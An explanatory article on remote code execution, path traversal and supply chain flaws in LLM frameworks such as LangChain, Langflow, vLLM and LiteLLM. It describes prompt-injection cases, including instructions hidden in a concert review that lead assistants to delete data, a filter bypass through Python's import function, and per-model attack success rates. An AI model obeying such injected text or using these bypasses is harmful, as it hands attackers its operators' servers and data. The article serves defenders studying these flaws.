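# Remote code execution, path traversal and supply chain compromise in LLM application frameworks

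## LLM application frameworks and where untrusted input reaches them

An LLM application framework is software for building applications around a large language model (LLM). The model takes in text and generates more text, but it can't open a company's files, query its database or send an email on its own, so frameworks supply those connections. The term covers libraries that programmers import into their code, visual editors for building applications as diagrams, gateways that pass requests to commercial models, and servers that run a model on an organisation's own hardware. Most of this software is new. LangChain, probably the best-known library, first appeared in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT.

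Attackers have got into LLM application frameworks in three main ways, all older than language models. In remote code execution (RCE), an attacker runs code of their choosing on someone else's machine over a network. In path traversal, a file name supplied from outside makes a program read or write outside the directory its developers intended. In a supply chain compromise, malicious code reaches users through a package, tool or build system they trust, so the victims install it themselves.

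### The layers of an application

*Demystifying LLM Supply Chain Vulnerabilities in the Wild* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) divides this software into a data layer that collects and stores documents, a model layer that trains and runs models, and an application layer that connects models to users and outside systems. A product usually combines several projects from these layers, and attackers have found different weaknesses in each.

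LangChain is an orchestration library that gives programmers a common way to call models from different companies and a way to define tools. Tools are ordinary functions, such as searching a database or sending a message, that a model can request by name. An agent is an application in which the model's output determines the next step. LangChain's *Philosophy* dates the library's first general-purpose agents to December 2022. Those agents prompted the model for JSON, a structured text format, and parsed the reply to find out which tool to run. Model companies have since built that format into their own interfaces, but text from the model still selects a function and fills in its arguments.

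Langflow does a similar job through a visual interface. Users connect boxes, each representing one step, into a "flow", which they can then serve over the public internet. A box can contain custom Python. Langflow's *Security* describes the interface as a "code execution platform" where code has full access to the server process, its files and its network. Langflow also doesn't isolate users who share a process from each other. Running code is therefore a feature of Langflow, and the flaws described in a later section let strangers use it.

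LangGraph, a companion library to LangChain, runs an agent as a graph of steps, and a component called a checkpointer saves a snapshot of the agent's state after each step. According to LangChain, a two-step graph produces four snapshots: an empty one, one with the user's input, and one after each step. The snapshots let a conversation resume the next day, a person approve an action before the agent continues, and a crashed run restart from the last good step. They are stored in a database such as SQLite, PostgreSQL, MongoDB or Redis. Saving a snapshot converts objects in the program's memory to bytes, and loading it converts the bytes back into objects. Turning stored or transmitted bytes back into objects is called deserialisation, and it can run code if the format allows it.

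LiteLLM is a gateway that offers one interface to more than 100 models. An organisation can point all its applications at a single address, where the gateway adds the right model provider's key and forwards the request. Staff receive "virtual keys" with budgets attached, and the real keys stay in one place.

Organisations that run their own models often use vLLM, a server that loads a model and answers requests over HTTP. An operator can set an API key (a password for programs), but according to vLLM's *Security*, the key protects only addresses that begin with /v1, /v2, /inference or /cohere. It does not protect /invocations, which accepts the same kinds of model request, or /update_weights, which changes the model itself. *Security* advises operators to put the server behind a proxy that allows only chosen addresses.

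The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting an application to outside tools and data. The application, or host, connects to an MCP server, which offers documents, prompt templates and tools. The server can be a local process on the user's machine or a remote service that somebody else runs. The Model Context Protocol specification warns that "Tools represent arbitrary code execution", and that the protocol cannot itself enforce the specification's consent rules. In a release notice of July 2026, Model Context Protocol (2026) put downloads of its main development kits at close to half a billion a month. Automated builds download the same package repeatedly, so that figure is a poor estimate of the number of users, but the protocol is plainly widespread.

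### One request, from installation to answer

In security, a sink is an operation where untrusted data does harm, such as evaluating code, starting a shell or opening a file. Finding a flaw mostly means finding a route from a point where outside data enters to a sink, with no adequate check on the way. The example here is an application that answers employees' questions from a company's documents. It follows the steps of LangChain's tutorial for this kind of application, with file uploads and an outside tool added.

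Outside data enters an application through its packages before any user asks a question. The developer installs the framework from a public package registry, such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. The installer also fetches the framework's dependencies, then the packages those depend on. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues, 2026) notes that these transitive dependencies expand the attack surface, so that one bad package can affect thousands of projects. A malicious package doesn't need a sink because it is already code, and it runs with the application's own permissions, sometimes during installation.

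Next the application builds its index. It loads the documents and splits them into chunks, because a model can't process a large collection at once. An embedding model turns each chunk into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. The application saves both the chunks and the numbers in a vector store, a database it can search by similarity. The tutorial indexes a hand-picked list of LangChain's own pages, but real deployments often let people upload files. An attacker who uploads a file controls its contents, which go to a parser, and its name. If the code joins that name to a folder path without checking it, the application has a path traversal flaw.

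A request that carries a user's question often carries other input too. In Langflow, a request can include "tweaks" that override a flow's settings at run time. vLLM accepts URLs for images and audio and fetches them itself. Unless the operator has restricted the permitted domains, a caller can supply a URL that points inside the company's network and make the server send requests there (server-side request forgery).

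The application then searches the vector store for the chunks closest to the question and combines them with the question and the developer's instructions into one prompt. This allows prompt injection, in which the model follows instructions in its input from someone who had no authority to give them. The injection is indirect when the instructions come from a document or web page instead of from the user. Anyone who can get a document into the index can attempt an indirect injection. The tutorial's prompts tell the model to treat retrieved text as data, but LangChain concedes that this is not reliable protection and warns, "No prompt or delimiter strategy fully prevents indirect prompt injection".

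The prompt passes through the gateway to the model server, which returns an answer. That answer is another entry point for untrusted input, because whoever wrote a retrieved document may have shaped it. Programmers can easily mistake it for internal data because it comes from the company's own server. If the application only displays the answer, the harm is mostly a wrong or misleading reply. The risk is greater when the framework passes the output to a Python interpreter, to a database as a query, or to a tool that opens files. The tutorial has a modest case of this, in which the search tool writes each chunk to a file and helper agents then open the files by path. vLLM operators can also enable a code interpreter, which runs Python written by the model inside a Docker container, a partly isolated environment. The vLLM developers caution that the container has no network isolation by default,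 so the code may be able to reach internal services.

If the employee asks about remaining leave, the model might request a lookup from the personnel system over MCP. The application adds the result to the prompt and calls the model again, so the result carries the same risk as a retrieved document. Tool descriptions, which the model reads when choosing a tool, also carry this risk. Under the MCP specification, developers should treat these descriptions as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

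Meanwhile, the checkpointer has been saving snapshots of the application's state. When the employee returns the next morning, the application loads and deserialises the latest one, which may contain anything that came in the day before, from the upload to the tool's reply. Developers tend not to check saved state because their own program wrote it. An attacker who can write to the database, or get data of the right shape into the snapshot, can exploit this missing check.

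### Why attackers want these programs

An attacker who compromises an LLM gateway mostly gains credentials. The examples in LiteLLM's *Getting Started* put keys for OpenAI, Anthropic, Azure and Amazon's cloud into environment variables, which any code running in the same process can read. This is ordinary practice, and a gateway can't work without keys, but an attacker who runs a few lines of code there may gain access to every model account the organisation has. According to LiteLLM's documentation, the gateway's administrative functions also use a master key and a PostgreSQL database. An attacker can use stolen model keys immediately at the organisation's expense, while cloud keys may give access to storage, databases and other machines. Attackers have also planted malware in LiteLLM's releases, which the section on poisoned packages covers.

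On a rented cloud machine, an attacker may not need to find a key, because cloud providers run a metadata service at a fixed internal address that commonly returns temporary credentials for whatever the machine has permission to use. The vLLM developers mention this service in their warnings about both media addresses and the code interpreter.

A vector store holds a copy of the documents an application uses, often gathered from several departments. Langflow users can access its database connections directly. Model servers have expensive graphics processors.

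Wang and colleagues examined 63,243 LLM services on the public internet and found that 45.6% had at least one publicly known, remotely exploitable vulnerability. They linked 35.5% of the problems to model tampering, 21.1% to GPU abuse and 18.1% to exposure of sensitive datasets. However, Ollama, Open WebUI and Dify accounted for over 90% of the vulnerable services, so the 45.6% figure describes those three projects better than frameworks in general.

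### How to read a security advisory

When someone finds a flaw in one of these projects, the maintainers normally publish an advisory that lists the affected versions, the fixed version, the cause and a few standard labels. A CVE identifier, such as CVE-2025-12383, is the flaw's public name. According to Resilient Cyber, CVE records are supplied by CVE Numbering Authorities, organisations that are each responsible for a defined set of products. A CWE number classifies the type of mistake, such as CWE-94 for code injection, CWE-502 for deserialisation of untrusted data and CWE-22 for path traversal. Shifat and colleagues point out that an advisory for spacy-llm, a language-processing package, is correctly labelled as code injection, but the labels don't show that an attacker could reach the flaw through prompt templates and model-generated text, so readers have to work that out from the description.

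The CVSS score measures a flaw's severity from 0 to 10. Its base part combines how easily an attacker can exploit the flaw with how much damage follows. In version 3.1, if the damage stays within the vulnerable component, the base score is the sum of an impact figure and an exploitability figure, rounded up to one decimal. Complete loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability gives an impact of about 5.87. Exploitability is 8.22 multiplied by four factors: 0.85 if the attack works over a network, 0.77 if it is simple, 0.85 if it needs no account and 0.85 if it needs no action from a victim. That comes to 3.89, and the total rounds up to 9.8, a score that is common in advisories about remote code execution.

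If a second scorer judges the same flaw's attack complexity to be high, the factor 0.77 becomes 0.44, the score becomes 8.1, and the flaw drops from "critical" (9.0 and above) to "high". Scorers do differ on this. CITS3007's *CVSS scores*, a university lab sheet, describes a flaw whose attack complexity NIST, the US standards institute, rated low and the software company Red Hat rated high. The version of the standard also matters. Minimus, a supplier of container images, lists CVE-2025-12383 at 9.4 under version 4 from one body and 7.4 under version 3 from the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which NIST runs. RogoLabs' *The Consensus Engine* finds that when NVD and GitHub have both scored a flaw, their scores differ more often than they match.

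Independent severity scores are also getting scarcer. NIST used to score almost every known flaw, but since April 2026 it no longer routinely adds a score when the body that issued the CVE has already given one (NIST, 2026). The Hacker News (2026) reports that NIST also moved its unprocessed backlog from before March 2026 into a "Not Scheduled" category. A missing NVD score on a recent flaw is therefore no indication of its severity.

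A high CVSS score does not show that anyone has exploited a flaw, and according to NVD, "CVSS is not a measure of risk". The US cybersecurity agency CISA lists flaws with evidence of active exploitation in its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue (KEV). These are among the flaws that NIST still analyses in depth, according to ThaiCERT's *NIST Adjusts Vulnerability Database Policy to Focus on High-Risk Threats* (2026). A flaw's absence from KEV is weak evidence of safety, because CISA can list it only after somebody notices and reports an attack.

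### Hashes and signatures

Cryptographic hashes and digital signatures come up repeatedly in the sections on poisoned packages and logs. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file. SHA-256, a common method, always produces 64 hexadecimal characters. Changing a single byte of the file gives a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. A digital signature is computed from a file's hash using a private key that only the signer should have. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key signed that exact file. A signed malicious file also passes this check, so a valid signature doesn't show that the code is safe. It also doesn't show whose key was used. The section on signed provenance explains how certificates, attestations and transparency logs address that problem.

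## How often each class of flaw is reported

Three teams have collected advisories for LLM software and counted which kinds of flaw come up most. Path traversal leads one count by a wide margin but comes sixth in another, and estimates of the share of flaws that involve a language model range from about 1% to about 35%. Most of these differences come from what each team collected and how it sorted the material.

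### What each team counted

Wang and colleagues, who also ran the scan of exposed services described earlier, collected 529 vulnerabilities from 75 projects, reported between January 2023 and October 2024. Their numbers below come from the first version of *SoK* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), unless the text mentions the revised version. They searched the CVE list, GitHub's advisory database, the publications of four security companies, and huntr, a "bug bounty" site that pays people to report flaws in AI software. Removing duplicates and irrelevant projects left 597 candidates, 397 of them from huntr.

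Two researchers read the reports and labelled each flaw's root cause. They measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance (0 is chance-level agreement, 1 is perfect). They scored 0.65 on a first tenth of the material and 0.91 on another tenth, after a session to clarify the guidelines. The labels are therefore consistent, although agreement between two colleagues who trained together doesn't show that another team would choose the same categories.

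Only some of the 529 flaws are in frameworks in the narrow sense. User interfaces and finished applications account for 210, tools for logging and managing models for 124, and orchestration libraries, gateways and model servers for 64.

Shifat and colleagues used keywords such as "llm", "langchain" and "mcp" to collect 295 advisories that GitHub published between January 2025 and January 2026. Of these, 35 concern packages whose main purpose is unrelated to language models. The team tallied the CWE numbers already assigned to all 295 advisories. They then drew 100 at random from the other 260 and labelled them by hand against the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications, a list of risks from a security non-profit. An advisory could get several labels. Supply chain was applied 44 times, excessive agency (giving a model more authority than is safe) 20 times and prompt injection 18 times.

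OWASP defines the supply chain category as risk from compromised models, data, tools or dependencies, but the team also applied it to ordinary flaws in libraries that other software builds on. The CWE label that most often accompanies it is operating system command injection, a coding mistake. The figure of 44 therefore does not measure how often attackers plant malware in packages.

Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, examined the narrower question of whether an attack needs the model to do anything. They started from the 230 open-source projects on huntr's list of targets and pulled 2,888 distinct records from three vulnerability databases. Five researchers then traced how the attacker's input reached the sink in each case. They kept 116 flaws in a set named LiLCVE. The model takes part in 41 of these by writing the code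 or query that does the damage, choosing a tool or its arguments, or producing output that another component mishandles. The other 75 are flaws in LLM software that can be exploited without the model, such as a path traversal through an ordinary request.

The paper excluded the remaining 2,772 as unrelated to LLMs and gives little detail on the criteria. That exclusion is hard to reconcile with Wang and colleagues' finding of several hundred ordinary flaws in LLM projects over a shorter period.

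### The shares of each class

The table gives the classes that the teams separated. The percentages are calculated from each team's counts.

| Class | Wang and colleagues: 529 flaws, 2023–2024 | Shifat and colleagues: 295 advisories, January 2025–January 2026 | Ma and colleagues: 41 flaws that need a model, 2023–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code injection | 29 (5.5%), CWE-94 | 24 (8.1%), CWE-94 | 20 (48.8%), model-written code or expressions |
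| Operating system command injection (CWE-78) | 26 (4.9%) | 19 (6.4%) | not separated |
| Deserialisation (CWE-502) | 27 (5.1%) | 22 (7.5%) | not separated |
| Path traversal, CWE-22 alone | 43 (8.1%) | 18 (6.1%) | not separated |
| Path traversal, five CWE numbers | 130 (24.6%) | not given | not separated |

Path traversal appears four times as common in the older set as in the newer one, almost entirely because the two studies counted it differently. The CWE list has several numbers for path traversal, which differ in details such as whether the attacker supplies a relative or an absolute path. Wang and colleagues grouped five of them. Shifat and colleagues listed the ten most frequent CWE numbers separately, and CWE-22 was the only path traversal number among them. CWE-22 alone accounts for 8.1% of the older set and 6.1% of the newer one, and the later dates or the different mix of projects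 could easily explain the remaining difference.

Code execution flaws are split across several CWE numbers, including CWE-94, CWE-78 and CWE-502, so the count for any one number understates how common they are. Together, these three account for 82 of the 529 flaws (15.5%) and at most 65 of the 295 advisories (22%). The advisory count is an upper limit because one advisory can carry more than one CWE number.

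Of the 41 flaws that require a model, nearly half involve a program running code or an expression that the model wrote. Seven involve database queries the model wrote, and seven involve tool use. Four come from an application displaying the model's output unsafely, and three from parsing it unsafely.

The revised version of the paper by Wang and colleagues lists 121 path traversal flaws and 20 under CWE-94, down from 130 and 29 in the earlier version, though the total is still 529. The revision also puts "LLM-specific" flaws in a separate group, which may include some of the missing ones.

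### Why the counts mislead

The number of flaws reported in a project depends heavily on how many people are looking for them. In the set of 529 flaws, four projects (AnythingLLM, MLflow, Lunary and PaddlePaddle) account for 178, about a third. Their code may be worse than that of the other 71 projects, or bounty hunters may have spent more time on them, and the totals fit either explanation. Two of the three teams also relied on huntr, one for most of its reports and the other for its list of projects, so any agreement between their results is weaker evidence than it looks.

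OpenClaw, an open-source personal AI agent, is an extreme case. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) covers 470 advisories for it, far more than Shifat and colleagues found across all LLM-related packages in a year. *ASTELD* (2026), a paper on classifying agents, counts more than 100 tracked advisories and more than ten CVEs for OpenClaw, and notes that vendors that group records differently reported larger totals. A ranking of frameworks by number of flaws would place OpenClaw near the top or in the middle, depending on the count used.

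One mistake can also produce several CVEs. Wang and colleagues found fixes for 300 of their 529 flaws and judged 24 of the fixes ineffective. Those 24 led to 34 further vulnerabilities, so at least 34 entries in the set are recurrences of earlier flaws. Path traversal was the worst affected. In MLflow, for example, attackers could bypass a corrected path check by encoding the file name differently. CVE counts can also be too low, because some projects patch flaws without requesting a CVE, and studies that start from CVE records will miss those flaws.

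Counts also depend on how each flaw is labelled. *Antiproof* (2026), a paper on automated flaw detection, lists its test cases by class and CWE number. It classes two Langflow flaws as code injection, but lists one under CWE-94 and the other under CWE-306, which means missing authentication. Either label is defensible when a stranger can run code without logging in, but a count of CWE-94 includes only one of them. The same list has an MLflow path traversal under CWE-78, the number for command injection.

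None of the counts records whether anyone used a flaw in an attack, so a flaw that criminals exploit every day counts the same as one that a single researcher demonstrated on a laptop. The measurements of exposed servers estimate how many machines attackers could break into, not how many they did. This applies to both Wang and colleagues' 45.6% of live services and the 15,000 or more OpenClaw installations that *ASTELD* reports as open to known code execution flaws.

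### Whether these are ordinary software bugs

Shifat and colleagues conclude that LLM software shows no new class of code-level weakness, and that most advisories fit long-established categories such as injection and deserialisation. The other studies also support the view that most of these flaws are ordinary bugs, but the proportion depends on the definition used.

The most lopsided figure comes from Ma and colleagues, who reviewed the 1,229 CVE records in the benchmark introduced by *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications* (2025) and found that only 11 (0.9%) describe attacks that need a model to work. A low figure was likely because the benchmark collects known vulnerabilities in the libraries that LLM applications depend on, and many of those libraries are general-purpose.

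The share in Ma and colleagues' set is 35% (41 of 116) after they discarded 2,772 records. It is 1.4% of all the records they collected.

In the revised paper, Wang and colleagues class 98 of their 529 flaws (18.5%) as LLM-specific, though the paper also gives this share incorrectly as 18.3%. Of the 98, 54 concern the handling of model files, prompt templates and datasets. Ma and colleagues would count flaws like these as conventional, because the harm happens while a program loads a file, before any model generates output. Their example is a crafted model file that runs code when the Transformers library opens it, and they note that unsafe deserialisation was a familiar problem long before LLMs. Removing the 54 would leave 44 LLM-specific flaws, or 8.3% of the 529.

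Wang and colleagues classify these flaws differently because developers, and the tools that trace untrusted data through a program, usually look for it in web requests and form fields. A model downloaded from a public site is also untrusted input, but standard tools often don't trace data from there. This distinction matters to someone writing a scanner, but much less to someone fixing the bug, since the dangerous operation is the same as in any other deserialisation flaw.

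Prompt injection, unsafe handling of model output and excessive agency are the three OWASP categories in which the model's behaviour is most directly part of the problem. Based on the overlaps that Shifat and colleagues report, a substantial minority of the hand-labelled sample, 29 of 100 advisories, carry at least one of these labels.

The finding of no new weakness class also needs a qualification. The CWE list already has a number for the unsafe use of model output, CWE-1426, and Wang and colleagues filed 28 flaws under it, but it is not among the ten most frequent numbers in the GitHub advisories. Shifat and colleagues tallied existing labels, which, as with the spacy-llm advisory, don't record whether a model was involved. The continuity they found holds for the faulty line of code, and they limit their claim to that level.

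### Whether the model makes a flaw harder to fix

Ma and colleagues used their 116 flaws to test whether flaws that need a model are about as easy to repair as other flaws. They used automated repair tools, which try to write a patch from a description of a vulnerability. They ran five tools with four language models each, for 20 combinations. A patch counted as a success only if the program still built, every attack in the tests failed and the normal functions still worked. The tests replayed fixed malicious outputs instead of calling a live model, so they measured whether the surrounding code was safe once a model had misbehaved.

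On average, the combinations of tool and model repaired 25.8% of the 41 flaws that need a model, 10.8 percentage points less than for the other 75. The gap varied between combinations. The best one, OpenHands with GPT-5.2-Codex, fixed 22 of the 41 (54%) and 42 of the 75 (56%). Aider fixed 27% and 45% with the same model.

The statistical evidence is also a little weaker than the paper suggests. The odds of a successful repair were 0.58 times as high for flaws that need a model as for other flaws, and the ratio was similar after adjusting for one factor at a time, such as programming language or severity. Adjusting for every factor at once raised the ratio to 0.78, and the paper gives no margin of error for that figure. With only 41 flaws, the true difference could be small.

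The most common failure was a patch that kept the software working but left the flaw exploitable. In one LlamaIndex flaw, a model could write a database query that created files on the server. The repair tool blocked a list of dangerous keywords, which also rejected harmless queries containing the word "attach". The developers had instead configured the database to block the dangerous operation. Developers' fixes for flaws of this kind were longer, with a median of 43 changed lines, compared with 14 for other flaws.

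Flaws in which a program runs model-written code were among the easier ones. About a third of attempts succeeded, probably because the dangerous call is in one obvious place. By contrast, *CVE-Factory* (2026) tested ten models on 190 CVEs from software in general and found code injection the hardest class to repair, with a success rate of 10.8%, compared with 17.9% for path traversal and 46.6% for command injection. The two studies used different tools, models and tests, so their rates aren't directly comparable, and 20 flaws is a small sample for calling any class easy.

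## Frameworks that execute code written by the model

Ma and colleagues collected 41 model-dependent flaws. Just over half are rated "critical", and the largest group of the 41 comes from programs that run code the model wrote. Developers often intend this. Language models make mistakes in arithmetic but write short programs fairly well, so a developer who wants a correct total can have the model write the calculation and the computer run it.

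An attack follows the same steps as legitimate use. The framework pastes a user's question, or text from a retrieved document, into a prompt that asks for code. The model returns text, which at this point is only a string of characters. The framework then passes the string to an interpreter. In Python, developers usually do this with exec, which runs a string as a program, or eval, which calculates the value of a string as an expression. The code runs inside the server's own process, so it can read every file, key and database that the server can. An attacker only has to influence the first step, either by asking for harmful code or by planting the request in a document that the application will retrieve. (Some servers also accept code directly, with no model involved, which the next section covers.)

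### LangChain's mathematics chains of 2023

Early versions of LangChain offered ready-made "chains", fixed sequences of steps around a model call. One of them, LLMMathChain, answered arithmetic questions. According to MITRE's *CVE-2023-29374* (2023), attackers could use prompt injection to execute arbitrary code with Python's exec in LangChain versions through 0.0.131. For example, someone using a chatbot built on this chain could ask it to run a program instead of solving an arithmetic problem.

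PALChain went further by having the model write a whole program to solve a word problem, a technique called program-aided language models, which gives the chain its name. GitLab's *CVE-2023-36095* (2023) lists the same fault in PALChain, again through exec. LangChain added checks on the generated code, but researchers soon found a way past them, described in the discussion of filters below.

LangChain also changed LLMMathChain to evaluate the model's expression with numexpr, a library for fast numerical calculation. GitLab's *CVE-2023-39631* (2023) describes code execution that was still possible through numexpr's evaluate function in LangChain 0.0.245 and was patched in 0.0.308.

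LangChain deprecated the mathematics chain in version 0.2.13 and announced its removal in 1.0, but according to LangChain's *LLMMathChain*, it survives, still deprecated, in the separate langchain_classic package. LangChain's *Migrating from LLMMathChain* recommends a calculator tool instead. The model calls the calculator with an expression, and the tool evaluates it using numexpr, which has no access to the program's global variables. The guide lists four advantages of this design, including fewer parsing errors and support for streaming, but none concerns security. The design narrows what the model's text can do, because a calculator accepts much less than exec does. However, the tool still evaluates a string that the model wrote, so its safety depends on numexpr.

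### Langflow's CSV agent

Three years later, Langflow shipped the older and riskier design without telling its users. Its CSV Agent, a component in the visual editor, answers questions about data in a CSV file. The user connects it to a chat input, a chat output and a language model, and gives the file's location. The component then calls a LangChain function that builds the agent.

That LangChain function has a setting named allow_dangerous_code. When it is on, the agent gets a tool that runs any Python the model writes. The setting lets programmers decide whether to accept that risk, but Langflow's code fixed it to "True". According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-376* (2026), an entry in a public database of open-source vulnerabilities, Langflow offered no switch in the interface and no environment variable to turn it off. Even a flow built to summarise a spreadsheet therefore let an attacker run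 commands on the server by sending a message that made the model request the Python tool and supply the code.

The flaw, CVE-2026-27966, affects all earlier releases up to the test version 1.8.0rc2, and MITRE's *CVE-2026-27966* (2026) lists 1.8.0 as the fixed version. The advisory recommends turning the setting off by default and offering a visible switch if users need the feature. The base score of 9.8 assumes an attacker with no account.

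Whether that score fits a given installation depends on who can edit its flows and who can only chat with them. Someone who can edit flows gains little, because Langflow already lets its users add custom Python. The flaw matters most when strangers can chat with a flow that they can't edit, such as a public assistant on a company's website, because it lets them take control of the server. The advisory describes only an attacker who types into the chat, but a CSV file from an outside supplier could plausibly carry the same instructions, since the agent reads the file's contents.

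In its 26 February 2026 assessment in the CVE record, CISA put exploitation at the proof-of-concept stage, meaning that a demonstration existed but CISA had no evidence of attacks. It also rated the flaw as easy to automate, with total technical impact.

### vLLM's parser for Qwen3-Coder

vLLM's flaw was in a conversion step that had no need to run code, unlike the Langflow case, where running Python was intended. Model families write their tool requests in different text formats, and vLLM has parsers that turn each format into structured data. Qwen3-Coder, Alibaba's programming model, uses a format resembling XML, in which every argument arrives as plain text. The parser converts each argument to the type the tool expects, so that "12" becomes the number 12. If it didn't recognise the type, it passed the text to Python's eval function, which runs text as code.

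OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2014* (2026), which reproduces the project's advisory GHSA-79j6-g2m3-jgfw (CVE-2025-9141), lists three conditions for an attack. The operator must have enabled automatic tool calling and selected the qwen3_coder parser, and the tool's definition must leave the argument's type missing or unrecognised. Callers normally send tool definitions with their requests, so an attacker could probably meet the third condition. They would then need to get the model to put their code in the argument, which should be easy with a model that people use to write code. Versions 0.10.0 and 0.10.1 have the flaw, and 0.10.1.1 fixes it.

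The advisory's severity score is 8.8 rather than higher because the attacker needs an account on the server. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-9141* gives the same reason for rating the flaw below critical. But an operator may not have set an API key, and according to vLLM's current documentation, a key doesn't protect the /invocations endpoint. If the affected versions behaved the same way, some attackers needed no account.

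The mistake was also visible before release. ranpox (2025) submitted the parser on 22 July 2025, and Gemini Code Assist, Google's automated code-checking tool, marked the eval call as a critical vulnerability because user input can influence a model's output. The review added that the maintainers could simply delete the call, because the parser would then treat the argument as plain text. A maintainer replied that they were "force merging this to unblock model usage" and added the code the same day. According to Wiz's *CVE-2025-9141*, the public disclosure and the patch both came 29 days later, on 20 August.

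### Tracing untrusted text to a sink

Researchers look for such flaws with taint analysis, which marks data from outside a program as tainted and follows it as the program copies it, joins it to other text and passes it between functions. A step that makes the data safe, such as converting it to a number, removes the mark. If marked data reaches a sink, the tool reports a possible flaw. In PALChain, the user's question is the source and exec is the sink. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) points out that researchers have applied taint analysis to web applications, operating system kernels and firmware for years, and that language models may be a new source of untrusted input for the same sinks.

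Static analysis reads source code without running it. It can cover execution paths that nobody has tried, but it needs a description of how each library moves data around. *Taint-Style Vulnerability Detection and Confirmation for Node.js Packages Using LLM Agent Reasoning* (2026) attributes many weaknesses of rule-based tools to the need to write and maintain these descriptions by hand. Dynamic analysis runs the program on chosen inputs and watches for side effects, such as a new file on disk. It raises fewer false alarms but misses any execution path that its inputs don't trigger.

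Taint analysis loses track of untrusted input when a program calls a language model. The program sends a prompt to a separate service and gets text back, and nothing in the program's code shows that the prompt shaped the reply. An analyst can get around this by treating every model reply as tainted. The tool will then find the path from the reply to `exec`, but it still can't determine whether an attacker could get a model to write the necessary text. Finding that out requires testing with a real model.

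*Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps* (2024), by Tong Liu and colleagues, presents LLMSmith, a system that uses lightweight static analysis to find paths from user input through the model to functions that execute code. It then uses crafted prompts to test whether an attacker can exploit those paths. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, 2026) reports that LLMSmith found 20 vulnerabilities in 11 frameworks, and that 11 of the vulnerabilities received CVE identifiers.

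*Make Agent Defeat Agent* (2025), by Fengyu Liu and colleagues, applied the approach to finished agents with a tool named AgentFuzz. Fuzzing means running a program on many generated inputs and watching for harmful effects. In one case, the application passed the model's reply to Jinja2, a Python library that fills in page templates. Jinja2 evaluates any expression between double curly brackets, so a reply that contained template syntax could run operating system commands. A programmer who searched the code for exec or eval would have missed this sink.

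Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian extend the same pattern beyond code execution. They describe eight classic web attacks that can reach a vulnerable component through a model, including database injection, command injection and server-side request forgery. Five have documented cases, and the other three are scenarios they constructed by analogy. They conclude that the model usually doesn't create the weakness but acts as a "confused deputy", a program with legitimate access that an outsider manipulates into using that access on their behalf.

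### Why a model's refusal is not a security boundary

Many models decline requests that look like attacks. In April 2026, Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian tested whether this protects an application against server-side request forgery. They excluded code execution, but the question of whether a model will refuse is much the same there. They built a concert-information assistant with one tool, which fetches any web address the model supplies. An administrative service on the same machine could list and delete users, and outsiders could reach it only through the assistant. The attacker could only send chat messages and post concert reviews.

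In four of the five scenarios, the attacker typed the request into the chat. In the fifth, the attacker hid instructions in a review, which the assistant read when an innocent user asked about the concert. The last column of the table shows the fifth scenario with a "hardened" system prompt, which listed the permitted addresses and told the model to refuse all others. Each figure is the number of successes in ten attempts.

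| Model | Probe an internal port | Read user records | Delete data | Delete data, empty reply | Hidden in a review, hardened prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 9 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| GPT-oss 120B | 3 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0 | 7 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
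| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The application was equally vulnerable in every row, so an operator who switched from GPT-5.2 to Llama would have seen attacks go from always failing to always succeeding, with no change to the code. The refusals also don't correspond to how harmful the action is. Gemini 3 Pro Preview never helped to probe a port, which is fairly harmless, but it carried out the deletion all ten times.

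The zeros may understate the risk. An attack that works one time in ten still fails ten times in a row about 35% of the time. The ten attempts also took place in a single conversation, where the model could see its earlier refusals, whereas a real attacker would start a new one. In most scenarios, an attempt counted as a success only if the assistant also repeated the result to the user, so some attempts recorded as failures may have sent the request. The researchers also didn't refine their prompts to defeat the stronger models.

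The hardened prompt stopped all the direct attacks on every model. Successful attacks through the hidden review fell from five to none on GPT-oss but rose from six to ten on Llama. The paper interprets the rise as hardening making matters worse, but the researchers also changed the attack for the hardened version, adding a fake notice that the list of permitted addresses had grown, and this stronger attack may account for the rise. Either way, the list failed because it was only text in the prompt, where the attacker could also add text.

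A security boundary is a check that an attacker can't pass by rewording a request, such as an operating system's file permissions. A model's refusal doesn't meet that standard because it is probabilistic. An attack with a 1% chance of success has a 63% chance of working at least once in 100 independent attempts. The application's developer also often doesn't control the model. Langflow's users choose their own, and a provider can change a model's behaviour with an update. Attacks are hardest for a model to refuse when they resemble ordinary work, as they do in a framework that asks the model for Python. Better instructions can lower the success rate, and *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* proposes adding them to tool descriptions as a complement to other defences.

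### Filtering the code and restricting the language

A framework can also check the model's code before running it. PALChain's filter first parsed the code into a syntax tree, a structured representation of the program. If the developer had forbidden imports, it rejected any import statement. If the developer had forbidden command execution, it rejected calls to the functions system, exec, execfile and eval.

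Researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks found the gap in September 2023. Python has a built-in function that imports a module from its name, given as text. In a syntax tree this looks like an ordinary function call rather than an import statement, and it wasn't among the four forbidden functions. An attacker could use it to load a module that starts other programs. OSV's *CVE-2023-44467* (2023) notes that this bypassed the fix for an earlier vulnerability, CVE-2023-36258. LangChain put a warning on the package's download page a day after the report and later added to the list of forbidden functions.

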